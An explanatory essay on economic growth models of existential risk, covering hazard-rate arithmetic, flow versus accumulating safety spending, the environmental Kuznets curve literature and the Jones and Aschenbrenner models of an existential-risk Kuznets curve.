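# The existential-risk Kuznets curve and its reliance on flow-based safety spending

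## Hazard rates, survival, and two ways to model safety

Some economic growth models predict that the risk of human extinction first rises as a society grows richer and its technology more powerful, then falls once people are rich enough to give up a good deal of consumption for safety. This pattern is called the existential-risk Kuznets curve, after a similar claim about pollution and income. If the pattern holds, getting richer makes humanity safer in the long run, even when every new technology is dangerous in itself.

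Whether the existential-risk Kuznets curve holds may depend on how safety works. The best-known version of the model assumes that the danger at any moment depends on what society spends on safety at that moment, much as a guard protects a building only while someone pays the wages. But a good deal of real protection outlasts the spending. A vaccine design or a method for testing AI models, for example, takes years to work out and then goes on protecting people, though perhaps not forever. A society that becomes rich overnight can hire guards the next morning, but it would still have to wait years for the results of research.

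In these models, an existential catastrophe is human extinction or an equally complete and permanent loss of human welfare. *Existential Risk and Growth* (Trammell and Aschenbrenner 2024), which contains the best-known of these models, uses this definition. In an interview with Fitch for the *Los Angeles Review of Books* blog, the philosopher Toby Ord used a broader one that also includes a collapse that permanently reduces humanity to foraging, or a totalitarian regime that never ends. The growth models count such outcomes only if they leave human welfare at about zero.

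### Hazard, cumulative risk and survival

The hazard rate is the chance per unit of time that the catastrophe happens, given that it has not happened yet. At a hazard rate of 0.1 percent a year, humanity has a one-in-a-thousand chance each year of not reaching the next. Trammell and Aschenbrenner assume a present hazard of about this level in their simulation, to match a figure the economist Nicholas Stern used in 2007, but nobody has measured it. If the rate stayed at 0.1 percent, humanity's chance of lasting a thousand years would be 0.999 to the power of 1,000, or about 37 percent.

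Long multiplications are awkward when the hazard changes from year to year, so the models add instead. Cumulative risk, written X, is the hazard rate added up over time, and the probability of survival follows from it:

survival = e^(−X), where e is about 2.718.

A thousand years at 0.1 percent a year gives X = 1, so the chance of survival is again e^(−1), or 37 percent. X can be larger than 1 because it is not a probability. The formula also works over short periods. Gan (2026), in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, studies a scenario in which humanity has a 75 percent chance of losing control of AI within eighteen months. That corresponds to X = 1.39, because e^(−1.39) is 0.25. Halving X in that scenario would raise the chance of survival from 25 to 50 percent.

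If the hazard stays constant at any level above zero, X grows without limit and the chance of surviving for ever is zero. Cutting the rate from 0.1 to 0.01 percent a year only delays extinction, with the chance of survival falling to 37 percent after 10,000 years instead of 1,000. For humanity to have any chance of surviving for ever, the hazard must fall towards zero fast enough to keep X finite.

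To show how fast the hazard needs to fall, the table below compares three cases that all start at 0.1 percent a year. In the first column, the hazard stays constant. In the second, it equals 0.1 percent divided by (1 + t/100), where t is the number of years from now, so it halves in the first century and in the long run falls in proportion to 1/t. In the third, it equals 0.1 percent divided by (1 + t/100)², so in the long run it falls in proportion to 1/t².

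| Chance of surviving for | Constant hazard | Hazard falls like 1/t | Hazard falls like 1/t² |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 years | 90% | 93% | 95% |
| 1,000 years | 37% | 79% | 91% |
| 10,000 years | 0.005% | 63% | 91% |
| 1,000,000 years | practically 0 | 40% | 90% |
| ever | 0 | 0 | 90% |

Survival in the 1/t column stays high for a very long time but still tends to zero. Once t is large, every tenfold increase in time adds about 0.23 to X, so X grows without limit. Under 1/t², each tenfold increase eventually adds only a tenth as much as the one before, and X never exceeds 0.1. Trammell and Aschenbrenner use the general rule that a hazard proportional to 1/t^κ leaves a positive chance of permanent survival only if κ is greater than 1. A hazard that shrinks by a fixed percentage every year also leaves a positive chance, because it eventually falls faster than 1/t^κ for any κ.

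These models allow survival "for ever" only because they leave out asteroids, supervolcanoes and other natural dangers, which would eventually wipe out humanity. Trammell and Aschenbrenner cite an estimate by Snyder-Beattie and colleagues that the natural hazard is below one in 870,000 a year, so human-made dangers matter far more over the next few thousand years.

By this arithmetic, if the present is dangerous, then either the hazard rate stays high and humanity has no long future, or the present is an exceptional period. The second possibility is the "time of perils" claim, usually credited to the astronomer Carl Sagan. It holds that existential risk is high now but will fall to a low level if humanity survives the next few centuries. Economists offer the Kuznets curve as a reason to believe this. The curve would mean that humanity is now advanced enough to destroy itself but not yet wealthy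 enough to spend much on safety, as Aschenbrenner suggested in an early draft.

In *High risk, low reward*, the philosopher David Thorstad calculates the expected value of the future if every century has the same value and carries the same risk. The future is worth only four centuries if the risk is 20 percent per century, and nearly a thousand if it is 0.1 percent. So someone who thinks the risk is high and will stay high should also think there is rather little future to save. Thorstad concludes that the case for the overwhelming importance of preventing extinction needs something like the time of perils. He ranks the Kuznets curve "among the best arguments" for the time of perils, but doubts that it succeeds.

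### Why a richer society would pay more for safety

The argument starts from diminishing marginal utility, the idea that an extra dollar adds less to a rich person's welfare than to a poor person's. Economists use γ (gamma) to measure how fast the value of an extra dollar falls as consumption rises. When consumption doubles, that value is divided by 2^γ, so it halves if γ = 1 and falls to a quarter if γ = 2.

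When γ = 2, the standard formula for welfare is 1 − 1/C, where C is consumption, measured so that living at C = 1 is no better than not living. Welfare is 0.5 at C = 2, 0.75 at C = 4, and 0.875 at C = 8, and it never reaches 1 however much consumption grows. Welfare has an upper limit whenever γ is above 1, and Trammell and Aschenbrenner take 1.5 as a central estimate from the macroeconomic literature. At γ = 1 there is no limit, because each doubling of consumption adds as much welfare as the last.

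Suppose this society gives up 1 percent of its consumption to lower the hazard. This lowers its welfare by about 1 percent at C = 2, but by only about a seventh of 1 percent at C = 8. The society also has more to lose at C = 8, because life is better there. *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) describes the result as a "pivot to safety", in which an increasingly wealthy society accepts slower growth in exchange for a better chance of survival.

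In most of these models, an imagined decision-maker called the planner chooses spending to maximise discounted expected welfare. "Expected" means that the planner multiplies the welfare of each future year by the chance that humanity still exists then. "Discounted" means that the planner gives less weight to welfare the further off it is. Trammell and Aschenbrenner's simulation uses a discount rate of 2 percent a year. At that rate, welfare a century from now counts for about 14 percent as much as welfare today, and welfare a thousand years from now for about two billionths as much.

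So the planner cares very little about whether anyone is alive in the year 10,000. The flow model's central result is that such a planner may still cut the hazard rate fast enough to give humanity a chance of surviving indefinitely, which is more surprising than if the planner cared a lot about the far future. But the planner is also an idealisation, because no one sets safety spending for the whole world, and each country has a reason to leave the spending to others.

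### Risk from having a technology and risk from developing it

The danger of growth also depends on whether the risk comes from having a technology or from developing a new one. The first kind, state risk, accumulates with time, while the second, transition risk, accumulates with progress. The EA Forum entry *State vs. step risk* credits the distinction to Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014), which calls transition risk "step risk". The entry's example of a state risk is an asteroid impact, which is more likely to happen by 2030 than by 2029 because there is an extra year for it to happen in. Trammell and Aschenbrenner's conference slides on *Existential Risk and Growth* (2025) give examples closer to growth theory. They classify knowing how to make nuclear weapons as a state risk, and running a virology laboratory at the frontier of research or building an AI whose effects are immediate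 and unknown as transition risks.

The two respond differently to speed. Imagine that humanity must pass through five levels of technology, spending twenty years at each with a hazard of 0.1 percent a year. The state risk adds up to X = 0.1. If progress runs twice as fast, humanity spends ten years at each level and X falls to 0.05. Now imagine instead that the danger lies in five inventions, each of which adds 0.02 to X at the moment someone makes it. X is 0.1 whether the inventions take a decade or a century, and the only way to lower it is to skip some of them or make them more carefully. (This assumes that two risky experiments at the same time are exactly as dangerous as the same two in sequence. Trammell and Aschenbrenner also study what happens when they are not.)

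Advanced AI plausibly carries both state risk and step risk. In Gan's model, state risk accrues each month because an AI system in use has repeated chances to act against its developers' intentions or fall into the wrong hands. Step risk accrues with each gain in capability because training a stronger system is itself dangerous. Slowing down adds months of state risk and does not directly change step risk, but it gives safety research more time. How much that helps depends on whether the research results last.

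### Spending that protects now and knowledge that accumulates

In a flow model, the hazard rate depends on current safety spending, not past spending. For example, testing wastewater for new pathogens protects a city only while the testing continues. Similarly, a ban on a risky production process reduces consumption each year it is in force and stops protecting society once it is lifted. Trammell and Aschenbrenner have measures like these in mind when their planner gives up consumption for safety. Durable inventions such as vaccines can enter their framework too, but as part of the general level of technology, which grows independently of the planner's choices.

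In a stock model, the hazard rate depends on safety knowledge accumulated from past spending. Write K for the stock of knowledge, H for this year's spending on it, and d for the depreciation rate, the share of the stock that stops protecting each year. Then

change in K = H − dK.

Spending adds to the stock, while forgetting and obsolescence reduce it. For example, experts retire without passing on what they know, a pathogen mutates until the old vaccine no longer matches it, or a test designed for chatbots misses failures that arise when AI systems act on their own for days.

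Suppose a society starts with no stock of safety, adds 10 units a year through spending, and loses 5 percent of the stock a year. The stock climbs towards 200 units, where the yearly loss of 10 cancels the yearly spending, and takes about fourteen years to get halfway there. Doubling the budget doubles that level, but the time to get halfway stays the same. If the society stops spending altogether, about half of the stock still protects it fourteen years later.

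The stock model's behavior therefore depends heavily on the depreciation rate. If d is zero, as Gan's baseline assumes, knowledge accumulates for as long as anyone adds to it. The effect can be large. In a companion paper, *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026), one year of safety research at the normal pace multiplies the hazard at every later level of AI capability by about 0.36. A year of a guard's wages has no such lasting effect. If all knowledge instead became useless within a year, K would never exceed the latest year's spending, and the stock model would become a flow model. Most real measures fall between these extremes. A vaccine's design, for example, may last for decades, but someone still has to make and inject the doses.

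The difference between the models is clearest when two societies have the same technology, income and safety budget of 10 units this year, but one has spent that much every year for half a century and the other started in January. A flow model gives them the same hazard rate. In a stock model with 5 percent depreciation, the first ends the year with about 184 units of protection and the second with about 10.

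## The environmental Kuznets curve and its failure for lasting pollutants, 1991–2004

The existential-risk Kuznets curve takes its shape from pollution economics, which took it from the economist Simon Kuznets. In 1955 Kuznets suggested that income inequality first rises and then falls as an economy develops. In 1991 Gene Grossman and Alan Krueger reported the same inverted U for air pollution.

Grossman and Krueger studied the likely effects of the North American Free Trade Agreement, whose critics expected economic growth to damage Mexico's environment. They compared pollution measurements from cities around the world with income per person. David Stern (2015) recounts in *The environmental Kuznets curve after 25 years* that concentrations of sulfur dioxide and fine smoke peaked at an income of about $4,000 to $5,000, roughly Mexico's level at the time. On this evidence, further growth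 would make Mexican air cleaner.

The World Bank popularized the idea in its *World Development Report* of 1992. Nemat Shafik's research for the report examined ten environmental indicators and found that local air pollution followed the curve, but municipal waste and carbon dioxide emissions per person kept rising with income.

### How well the evidence has held up

Income and emissions both tend to drift over the decades, and two drifting series can look related when neither affects the other. Stern (2003), in *The Environmental Kuznets Curve*, complained that very few studies had tested for this problem. Verbeke and De Clercq later generated large numbers of unrelated artificial series and found an inverted U 40 percent of the time.

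The estimated turning points also depend on which countries are sampled. For sulfur emissions, Stern and Michael Common estimated a turning point of $9,000 using only rich countries. When they included more poor countries, the estimate rose to over $100,000, so emissions effectively kept rising with income.

In the 2015 review, Stern separates the effect of growth from other changes over time. At average income, 1 percent more income per person was associated with nearly 1 percent more carbon dioxide and sulfur emissions. Sulfur emissions also had a downward trend of at least 1 percent a year that did not depend on growth. Such a trend can outweigh the effect of growth in a slow-growing rich country, but not in a fast-growing middle-income one. Concentrations of fine particles did follow an inverted U, with a turning point near average income, though the estimate was imprecise.

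Pollution can fall in rich countries without growth being the cause. This matters for the existential-risk version of the curve, which claims that growth itself eventually reduces the danger.

Arrow and colleagues (1995), in *Economic Growth*, raised a different objection. They acknowledged that people in poor countries may accept pollution because they cannot afford to put a pleasant environment ahead of material needs. But in Stern's summary, they criticized the World Bank's advice for assuming that damage done on the curve's upward slope would neither stop growth nor be too hard to reverse. Extinction violates that assumption because a society that dies out near the peak never reaches the downward slope.

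### Stokey's model of why pollution turns down

*Are There Limits to Growth?* (Stokey, 1998) presents a theoretical model, independent of these regressions, that shows why a sensible society might ignore pollution while poor and reduce it once rich.

Let y be the most an economy could produce with its dirtiest technique. It can choose a cleaner technique, at the price of producing less. Write z for the share of potential output that it keeps. Then

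consumption: c = yz
pollution: x = yz^β, with β greater than 1.

Suppose β = 2. Giving up 1 percent of consumption then lowers pollution by about 2 percent. Pollution does more harm per unit the more of it there is, so let the welfare loss be x²/4. (Trammell and Aschenbrenner's existential-risk model uses the same function for pollution, with the hazard rate in its place.)

With γ = 2 again, a poor economy where y = 0.5 loses 0.02 units of welfare if it gives up 1 percent of its consumption, because consumption is scarce. The cleaner air adds only 0.0025 units, because there was little pollution to begin with. Even for this first step, the loss is eight times the gain. The economy therefore uses the dirtiest technique and spends nothing on abatement (reducing pollution), so pollution rises in step with output.

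As output grows, the cost of giving up 1 percent of consumption falls and the benefit rises. With these numbers they meet at y = 1, where abatement starts. From then on the economy chooses its technique so that cost and benefit stay equal, which requires

c^(1−γ) = x².

The left side is proportional to the welfare lost by giving up 1 percent of consumption, and the right side to the welfare gained from the cleaner air. With γ = 2, the left side is 1/c, so if consumption quadruples, pollution has to halve. With γ = 1, both the left side and pollution stay constant. With γ below 1, giving up 1 percent of consumption reduces welfare more as people get richer, so pollution keeps rising even though the economy spends increasing amounts on reducing it.

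The table below shows the three cases. The last column gives the share of potential output that the economy gives up when γ = 2.

| Potential output | Pollution, γ = 0.5 | Pollution, γ = 1 | Pollution, γ = 2 | Output given up, γ = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0% |
| 1 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0% |
| 2 | 1.10 | 1.00 | 0.87 | 34% |
| 10 | 1.39 | 1.00 | 0.63 | 75% |
| 100 | 1.93 | 1.00 | 0.40 | 94% |

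β and the curvature of the damage affect how fast pollution falls, but whether it rises or falls depends only on whether γ is above 1. The same condition, γ above 1, puts an upper limit on welfare from consumption.

The last column is hard to believe as a description of real economies. Brock and Taylor (2004), in *Economic Growth and the Environment*, point out that the share of potential output going to abatement approaches 100 percent in Stokey's analysis. Most estimates for the United States put the cost of complying with environmental rules at no more than 1 or 2 percent of GDP. In Stokey's model, emissions per dollar of output also start to fall only when total pollution does, but *The Green Solow Model* reports that US data for 1950 to 2001 strongly contradict this.

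Brock and Taylor's alternative, the Green Solow model, keeps the share spent on abatement constant and lets abatement technology improve steadily by itself. Pollution rises while growth is fast, then falls once growth is slower than the improvement in technology. Stern finds the model unsatisfying, partly because it doesn't explain the constant share and partly because poor countries have not tended to grow faster than rich ones. Still, it produces an inverted U without anyone becoming more willing to pay for a clean environment. Seeing the curve in data would therefore not show that this mechanism, on which the existential-risk argument relies, is at work.

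### Lieb's model of a pollutant that lasts

In Stokey's example, pollution depends on the technique in use today, so a society that switches to a clean technique gets clean air at once. This is roughly true for some pollutants, such as sulfur dioxide, which stays in the atmosphere for one to four days, and carbon monoxide, which stays for one to three months. But carbon dioxide stays for about 125 years, and municipal waste piles up in landfills.

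In *The Environmental Kuznets Curve and Flow versus Stock Pollution*, Lieb (2004) collected more than thirty studies and found that short-lived pollutants, which Lieb treats as flows, mostly followed an inverted U, while municipal waste kept rising with income. Most studies of carbon dioxide found either a steady rise or a turning point at incomes higher than any in the data. Lieb built a model to explain the difference.

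The model has overlapping generations. People live for two periods, working when young, then consuming and suffering from pollution when old. Each government holds office for one period and cares only about people alive at the time. It taxes the wages of the young to pay for abatement in the next period. The young lend the rest of their wages to firms as capital, which produces the next period's output and emissions.

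There are two pollutants. The flow pollutant depends on the capital and abatement of the current period. The stock pollutant follows

stock next period = θ × stock now + new emissions,

where θ is the share that nature fails to remove, somewhere between 0 and 1. What people suffer from is the flow plus the stock, with the stock weighted by how harmful it is.

Because of the delay in this equation, the government spends nothing on abating the stock pollutant, however rich the country becomes. Today's young will be old next period, and past emissions have already fixed the stock they will face then. Abatement today would bring benefits only in the period after that, when they are dead, so the government sees no value in it. The next government is in the same position and also spends nothing.

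In Lieb's model, emissions of the stock pollutant rise each period as capital grows. The stock is always below the level at which natural removal would balance emissions, so it rises throughout the period Lieb studies, which ends when capital reaches its maximum.

Meanwhile, the government can still reduce the flow pollutant. A poor economy with little inherited pollution does not control it, as in Stokey's model. Later the growing stock makes total pollution worse, and each further unit of pollution does more harm. Reducing the flow is the only way people can get relief within their lifetimes, so spending on it increases enough to make the flow pollutant fall. Someone who measured only this pollutant would see a textbook Kuznets curve.

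Lieb then assumes that the stock pollutant is harmless. The flow pollutant behaves much as it does in Stokey's model, and its decline is no longer guaranteed. If the value of extra consumption does not fall fast enough, the flow pollutant keeps rising with income. The accumulating damage from the stock pollutant can therefore be the only reason the flow pollutant fell. Since the observed curves come from past data, Lieb concludes that they may be "bad news for us".

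An early turning point is not reassuring either. In the model, the flow pollutant often starts to fall at a lower income where the stock is larger or more harmful. This would help explain why studies find different turning points in different countries, but it also means that a country may clean its air early because a worse problem with lasting pollutants is building up.

Lieb's reasoning is sound if governments are short-sighted, but Lieb does not work out what a far-sighted government would do. Lieb defends the assumption of short-sightedness by arguing that governments cannot monitor every pollutant, and that voters notice cleaner air sooner than a smaller stock of something whose effects are decades away. That seems fair, but the evidence fits the theory less neatly. Sulfur dioxide is very short-lived, yet Stern and Common found that its emissions rise with income once the sample includes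 enough poor countries. Carbon dioxide is long-lived, but it is also a global problem, which would give each country a reason to neglect it even if it were short-lived. Municipal waste is a better example for Lieb because it is local and still follows no Kuznets curve.

The analogy with existential risk is also limited. In Lieb's model, neglect adds to a stock of damage that later generations inherit, whereas safety knowledge is a stock of protection that decays with neglect. Abatement does not accumulate in the model, since the equipment wears out completely after one period. The problem of delay still applies to existential risk, because a short-sighted government has little reason to pay for safety research that will protect only its successors.

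### When protection accumulates

An older model, which Lieb extended, comes closer to a stock of protection. John and Pecchenino (1994), in *An Overlapping Generations Model of Growth and the Environment*, treat environmental quality as something that people maintain. Write E for quality and b for the share of it that disappears each period without upkeep. Then

E next period = (1 − b)E − wear from consumption + improvement from maintenance.

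This is the equation for safety knowledge with an added term for degradation caused by consumption. Lieb objects that the equation makes little sense for an environment, because it implies that quality would settle at zero without human activity, and it is unclear what quality better than nature's would mean. A natural level of zero is quite reasonable for knowledge.

Here, too, the young pay for maintenance and the old benefit, but the benefit arrives one period later, while those who paid are still alive. That is enough to make them spend once they are rich enough. While capital is scarce or the environment is still good, they spend nothing, and environmental quality declines as consumption grows. Once maintenance becomes worthwhile, it can outpace the damage from consumption, and quality starts to improve. An accumulating stock therefore does not by itself rule out a Kuznets curve, but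 much depends on whether the benefits arrive within the lifetimes of the people who decide.

They may still spend the wrong amount. A unit of improvement leaves (1 − b) units for the next generation, (1 − b)² for the one after that, and so on, for a total of 1/b units including the original. If b is 10 percent, the total is ten units, but the generation that pays considers only the first, so maintenance is usually too low. John and Pecchenino find that in an economy with too much capital, however, people may also maintain the environment too much, and every generation could gain by consuming more. Their model also allows a trap in which a poor country with a degraded environment spends so much on upkeep that it never saves enough to become rich.

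A planner who looks ahead must instead decide when to start building the stock. Vogt-Schilb, Meunier and Hallegatte (2017) study this decision for climate policy in *When starting with the most expensive option makes sense*. Their stock is abatement capital, such as insulated buildings and clean power plants, and it follows the same equation as safety knowledge. The planner must keep total carbon emissions under a fixed limit at the lowest cost. They also assume that building faster costs more per unit, because skilled workers and factories are scarce, and that abatement capital beyond the amount needed to bring emissions to zero has no use.

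In the usual climate models, society chooses its level of abatement anew each year, so effort starts low and rises with the price of carbon. In the model with lasting capital, the price of carbon also starts low and rises, but the best investment path either starts at its highest level and declines, or rises for a while and then declines. A clean power plant built today is valuable both for the emissions it avoids this year and for those it will avoid later, when carbon is expensive.

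Vogt-Schilb and colleagues compared the two approaches with numbers from the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change for seven sectors, over the years 2007 to 2030. Both models had the same emissions limit and the same total discounted cost, and they gave similar carbon prices, $17 and $18.60 a ton. The results for the first year were far apart:

| | Abatement chosen afresh each year | Abatement as lasting capital |
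|---|---|---|
| Spending in the first year | $100 billion | $300 billion |
| Emissions avoided in the first year | up to 12 billion tons | less than 1 billion tons |
| Time to clean up the building sector | 5 years | 12 years |

In the flow-type model, society spends a third as much and achieves at least twelve times as much, because it can cut about 40 percent of global emissions almost immediately. In the other model, society spends more at the start and achieves little that year. A government that judged that second program by its first-year results would probably cancel it.

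However, durable capital justifies an early start only if building quickly costs more per unit than building slowly. Otherwise, the planner would wait until the carbon price was high enough and then clean up each sector all at once. The assumption that haste raises costs is separate from slow depreciation, but it is plausible for safety research, where a tenfold budget does not produce ten years of results in one year.

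This model also omits rising wealth and its effect on how much the planner values safety. The planner minimizes the cost of meeting a given emissions limit, so the model does not show whether a poor society should put growth first. John and Pecchenino's model does address that choice, and in it a poor generation spends nothing on maintenance, even though the effects of maintenance last.

Vogt-Schilb and colleagues also warn against treating capital and knowledge as the same thing. Designing a better wind turbine is different from installing turbines, and a bridge can outlive the engineering knowledge that went into it. Knowledge can keep lowering costs after emissions reach zero, but surplus clean power plants would be useless. This distinction affects how far their results apply to safety, because in their model investment eventually falls only when there is a limit to how much abatement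 capital is useful. Without that limit, investment would grow exponentially along with the carbon price.

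## The first growth models with existential risk, 2016–2023

In Stokey's and Lieb's models, pollution makes life worse but does not kill people. In *Life and Growth*, Jones (2016) studies growth when new technologies can kill people or save their lives, and finds that a society may prefer much slower growth in consumption than it could achieve, and in some cases no growth. Leopold Aschenbrenner then adapted Jones's model to human extinction and arrived at the existential-risk Kuznets curve.

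### Jones's game of Russian roulette

A full draft of the article, Jones (2013), opens with a society that must decide whether to do research. One person lives in each period and inherits enough knowledge to consume c. Without research, consumption stays at c. Research succeeds with probability 1 − π and raises consumption by a fraction g, but with probability π it causes a disaster that kills the person. Let u(c) be the welfare from consuming c, with death counted as zero. Research is worth the risk if

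(1 − π) × u(c(1 + g)) > u(c).

When g is small, this is nearly the same as

g > v × π/(1 − π),

where v is the value of a period of life as a multiple of what the person consumes. If v is 4, someone who consumes $20,000 a year values a year of life at $80,000.

The outcome depends on γ, which determines how v changes as people get richer. With γ = 2 and the welfare function 1 − 1/c from the first section, v equals c − 1, so it rises about as fast as consumption. With γ = 1, v is the logarithm of consumption and rises very slowly. With γ below 1, v never exceeds 1/(1 − γ).

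The gain and the danger from each round of research stay the same, so if v rises without limit, society eventually stops doing research. The table shows when this happens if each success adds 2 percent to consumption. At a consumption level of 1, life is no better than death.

| γ | Research stops at, if π = 0.1% | Research stops at, if π = 0.01% |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | never | never |
| 1 | 390 million | about 10^86 |
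| 1.5 | 118 | 9,900 |
| 2 | 21 | 197 |

Making research ten times safer postpones the end of growth by 114 periods when γ = 2. When γ = 1, growth ends in theory but not in practice.

An early draft, Jones (2010), replaces this all-or-nothing choice by letting each generation pick a growth rate. The death rate rises in proportion to growth. If γ is 1 or more, growth gradually slows to zero, and the danger disappears with it. Jones points out that the deaths could be separate accidents or a single disaster that kills everyone. If they are a single disaster, a society that avoids it until growth stops will survive forever. If γ is below 1, the disaster is certain to happen eventually, and growth continues until it does.

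If the death rate rises more than proportionally with growth, however, very slow growth is almost perfectly safe. Consumption then keeps rising without limit, even though growth still slows towards zero.

The danger in both versions is a transition risk. Nobody in these models can make a discovery safer, so the only protection is to make fewer discoveries.

### Consumption ideas and life-saving ideas

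Jones's richer model lets researchers work on safety. It has one sector for consumption goods and another for life-saving goods, such as drugs, airbags and lifeguards. Scientists find ideas, and workers use the ideas to make goods. In each sector,

output = (ideas)^α × workers
new ideas per year = (scientists)^λ × (existing ideas)^φ, with φ below 1.

Because φ is below 1, keeping ideas growing at a constant percentage rate takes more and more scientists, who come from a growing population. For each 1 percent rise in population, output per worker eventually rises by r percent, where r = αλ/(1 − φ).

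A person's death rate is h^(−η), where h is the quantity of life-saving goods per person. (Jones writes β for η.) If η is 0.3, 1 percent more of these goods lowers the death rate by about 0.3 percent.

If society always puts the same share of its workers and scientists into each sector, both sectors grow at the same rate and the death rate falls towards zero. A planner can do better by changing the shares over time, but which sector's share should grow depends on two opposing effects. As life-saving goods become more plentiful, fewer deaths remain to prevent. But if γ is above 1, each life becomes more valuable relative to consumption.

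If γ is greater than 1 + η, the effect of the rising value of life dominates, and the planner moves nearly everyone into the life-saving sector in the long run. If γ is less than 1 + η, nearly everyone ends up making consumption goods.

Even in the first case, consumption keeps growing, though below its feasible rate. With γ = 2, η = 0.3 and r = 1, Jones's formula gives 53 percent of that rate. Unlike in the roulette model, growth does not have to stop, because people can lower the death rate without giving up new discoveries. Total GDP grows as fast as before because it includes life-saving goods.

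Jones estimates η from American data. Between 1960 and 2007, the age-adjusted death rate fell by 1.2 percent a year while real health spending rose by 4.1 percent a year, which gives an η of about 0.29. The planner should therefore favor life-saving goods if γ is above roughly 1.3. American research did shift in that direction, with health's share of research spending rising from about 7 percent in 1960 to about 25 percent in 2007.

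The evidence on γ is mixed. Two studies that followed the value of life over time found that it rose about twice as fast as income, which suggests a γ of around 2. A review that compared many studies found that it rose more slowly than income.

All of this evidence concerns ordinary deaths. A patient who buys a drug gets most of the benefit, whereas a country that pays to prevent human extinction shares the benefit with every other country. People's growing willingness to spend on health is therefore weak evidence that they will pay for existential safety.

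### Aschenbrenner's hazard formula

Aschenbrenner, in the 2019 draft of *Existential Risk and Growth*, keeps Jones's two sectors but replaces the individual death rate with a hazard rate for all of humanity:

hazard = constant × C^ε × H^(−η).

C is total consumption, and H is the total output of safety goods, which range from laboratory protection to nuclear non-proliferation treaties. Aschenbrenner also writes β for η. Consumption adds to the danger, unlike in Jones's richer model. The formula uses totals instead of amounts per person because the danger can depend on totals. For example, the climate responds to the world's total emissions.

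If C and H both double, the hazard is multiplied by 2^(ε − η). Aschenbrenner calls the difference ε − η the scale effect of existential risk. With ε = 0.4 and η = 0.3, doubling both raises the hazard by 7 percent. The sign and size of this effect lead to three cases:

| Scale effect | Fixed share of resources for safety | Planner, γ at most 1 | Planner, γ above 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Negative (ε below η) | hazard falls to zero, survival possible | hazard falls to zero, survival possible | hazard falls to zero, survival possible |
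| Moderate (ε above η) | hazard grows without limit, extinction certain | hazard settles at a constant level, extinction certain | hazard eventually falls to zero, survival possible |
| Large ((ε − η)/η above r) | extinction certain | extinction certain | extinction certain |

When the scale effect is negative, growth makes the world safer even if people never become more willing to pay for safety.

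The existential-risk Kuznets curve occurs in the moderate case with γ above 1. The hazard first rises as the economy grows, then falls as the planner moves workers and scientists into safety.

The planner's trade-off determines how fast the hazard eventually falls. One percent more consumption makes people better off but raises the hazard by ε percent. The planner never lets the expected loss from the higher hazard exceed the benefit of the extra consumption. In the long run the two become nearly equal, so the hazard must fall as fast as the value of the future rises relative to that benefit. That rate is γ − 1 times the growth rate of consumption per person.

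The hazard can fall very slowly. With γ = 1.5, ε = 0.4, η = 0.3, r = 1, and a population growing by 1 percent a year, consumption per person could also grow by 1 percent a year, but the planner holds that growth to about 0.22 percent. The hazard then falls by 0.11 percent a year, so it takes more than 600 years to halve. It still falls by a constant percentage, so cumulative risk stays finite.

In the third case, even a society that puts almost everyone to work on safety cannot reduce the hazard. Suppose ε = 0.4, η = 0.25 and r = 0.5, and consumption per person stays constant. When the population grows by 1 percent, so does total consumption, which raises the hazard by 0.4 percent. Output of safety goods grows by at most 1.5 percent, 1 percent from extra workers and 0.5 percent from new ideas. This lowers the hazard by only 0.375 percent, so the hazard still rises.

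If η were 0.3 instead, the same growth in safety goods would lower the hazard by 0.45 percent, and humanity would have a chance of surviving forever. Nobody can measure η accurately enough to tell 0.25 from 0.3.

Stopping population growth would not solve the problem either. Under the draft's own equation for ideas, a constant number of scientists would keep improving safety technology, though its percentage growth rate would keep shrinking. This contradicts Aschenbrenner's statement that the technology would stop improving and the hazard would stay high. With η = 0.25, r = 0.5 and λ = 1, the hazard would fall in proportion to 1/t^0.125, but permanent survival is possible only if the exponent is above 1, as the first section explained.

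Aschenbrenner thinks the scale effect is probably positive. Technological danger and the share of output spent on safety both seem to have grown over the past century, which is possible under the hazard formula only if ε is greater than η. However, Aschenbrenner found no good data on safety spending, and nobody has measured the hazard. The draft also treats the third case as a real possibility, but sets it aside because no one could change the final outcome in that case.

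### The simulated curve

To draw the curve, Aschenbrenner chose γ = 1.5, ε = 0.4, η = 0.3, a discount rate of 2 percent a year and population growth of 1 percent a year. He set the other values to match four rough facts about the present: a hazard of about 0.1 percent a year, growth in consumption per person of about 1 percent, 95 percent of workers making consumption goods, and a year of life worth four times a year's consumption.

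The simulation covers 1,600 years, with the present at year 600. The hazard is still rising at that point, peaks some time in the coming centuries, and then declines. The planner moves workers into safety early and starts moving scientists only later.

Humanity's chance of surviving for ever, starting from today, comes out at 19.3 percent. This corresponds to X = 1.65, the same cumulative risk as about 1,650 years at today's hazard. The figure depends heavily on the assumed starting point. If the hazard were half as high at every date, the chance of survival would be 44 percent.

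Aschenbrenner then doubled the model's population growth to 2 percent for thirty years. The economy grew faster and the hazard rose faster at first, but people became rich enough to want more safety sooner. The probability of survival rose from 19.3 to 20.8 percent. A temporary boom, with forty years of 2 percent population growth followed by forty years of none, left the population no larger than it would otherwise have been. The boom added some danger without making people permanently richer, so the probability of survival fell by about 0.17 percentage points.

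More patience would also increase spending on safety. Once people are fairly rich, halving the discount rate roughly doubles the weight the planner gives to survival. Doubling consumption multiplies this weight by 2^(γ − 1), or 1.41 when γ = 1.5, which has about the same effect as cutting the discount rate from 2 to 1.41 percent.

Data will not confirm or refute the curve any time soon. Aschenbrenner notes that someone who looked only at the few hundred years around the present would probably see nothing but rising risk. People living after the thirty years of faster growth would also conclude that growth had made the world more dangerous, and people might still think so centuries later.

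The long timescale is also a problem for anyone who expects the worst dangers within decades, because the curve takes a few centuries to turn down. A 2020 version of the paper reports the same inverted U.

### Ideas that last and goods that do not

Aschenbrenner's model is a hybrid of the flow model and the stock model. Safety ideas accumulate and never lose their value, so their depreciation rate is zero. But ideas do not lower the hazard by themselves. The hazard depends on H, the safety goods that people are producing now, and

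H = (safety ideas)^α × workers now making safety goods.

With η = 0.3, the hazard immediately rises by 23 percent if half of these workers leave, doubles if 90 percent leave, and roughly quadruples if 99 percent leave. As the last workers leave, the hazard rises without limit, even though society still has every safety idea it ever discovered. Rehiring everyone would immediately return the hazard to its old level.

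The formula can't be right at this extreme, because humanity survived a century or two ago, when Aschenbrenner estimates that people made almost no effort to reduce existential risk. But the direction of the effect is realistic for many kinds of protection, such as vaccines, which someone has to keep making.

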